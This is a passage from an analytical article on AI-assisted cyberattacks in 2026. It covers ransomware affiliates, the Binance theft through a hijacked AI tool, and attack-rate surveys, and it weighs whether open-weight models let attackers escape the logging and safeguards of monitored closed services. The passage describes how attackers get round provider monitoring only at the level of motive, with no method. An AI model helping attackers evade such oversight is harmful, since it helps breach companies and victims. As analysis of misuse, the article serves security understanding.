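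The affiliates mostly got in through known flaws in companies' remote-access equipment and then relied on victims having reused passwords, which did not require the rare capabilities of Mythos Preview. AI let them work on many victims at once. By their own records, they had mixed results against the security software that large companies use. This supports the view of experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that well-established security measures can largely control the threat.

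The Binance theft was by far the most expensive case, but it is the weakest evidence about models that attackers can download, because restricting access to hacking models would not have protected Binance from the misuse of its own software. Ma attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found a hijacked AI tool and months of preparation, including sham job interviews. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

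### Whether open weights removed the main friction

Saxe expected open weights to matter more than Lambert did. Writing shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, he argued that attackers had held back from using frontier models because closed services logged everything they did, which could later expose their methods and targets even if they got past the safeguards. With GLM-5.2, they could work privately on their own machines. Saxe predicted a black market in uncensored open-weight models, like the existing markets for stolen passwords and malware, and thought attackers would probably automate much of their work before the end of the year.

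The October attacks fit his timing but fit his explanation less well, because the hacker who breached about 100 companies still used Claude Code three months after GLM-5.2 came out, and the ransomware affiliates still used a commercial hosting service. Both could have run a downloaded model instead. They may have found that inconvenient, or may not have feared an American company's logs.

But attackers who use monitored services are easier to find, so the known cases may overstate how often attackers rely on closed models. Miessler's *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a ledger of published reports, names the model in only 119 of 289 cases. The other 170 could include many attacks that used privately run open-weight models, or very few.

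If Saxe is right, developers of closed models should eventually see less misuse by skilled attackers while the number of AI-assisted attacks keeps rising. Investigators should also find more open-weight models on machines they seize from criminals. No public figures on misuse or seized machines would settle the question.

### A gradual rise or a jump

The best figures on attacks in October come from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, published by Claims Journal. Most reported large increases, but the firms did not all measure the same thing:

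| Firm | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72 percent on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60 percent on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41 percent on a year earlier; severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen | Up 27 percent on a year earlier |
| Sophos | Level with a year earlier; billable hours up 23 percent |
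| Huntress | Level with a year earlier |

A comparison with the previous year can't distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden jump. Rapid7's 41 percent increase could come from steady growth of 2.9 percent a month or from a single jump in October. Rapid7's vice president, Christiaan Beek, described the increase as a year-long climb.

Cisco's figure looks more like a jump than steady growth. Incidents would have had to rise by about 20 percent every month since January for October to reach double the average of the year so far. At that rate they would increase almost ninefold in a year, far more than any firm in the survey reported.

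Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. A modest rise in attacks can cause a huge rise in refusals, because a firm that is already full has to refuse every new client. If three firms turn away the same victim, all three may also include it in their counts of requests. Staff can be busy with work other than attacks, too. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes defenders struggling with attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms at the same time.

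Miessler's ledger covers a longer period:

| Year | Reported AI-assisted attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At the same rate, 2026 would end with about 200 reported attacks, two and a half times as many as in 2025. The total had tripled in 2025, so its growth did not speed up after open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview. What AI did during the attacks changed more, but that change began in 2025. The ledger counts only published reports, and investigators may now be more likely to look for AI. It also omits any recent attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

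Better data would come from firms that watch a stable group of customers, with severe incidents counted by the month of the break-in rather than the month of discovery. Researchers could then look for a change after 28 August, particularly in attacks that used new exploits of the kind GLM-5.3 can write. If those attacks jumped while password theft and scams changed little, that would suggest the published weights made a difference. A steady climb that began before August would point to causes already at work, such as better closed models and better tools.

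The same comparison for attacks on whole networks has barely begun. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after Black October and the Binance theft, so the model can't have contributed to either.
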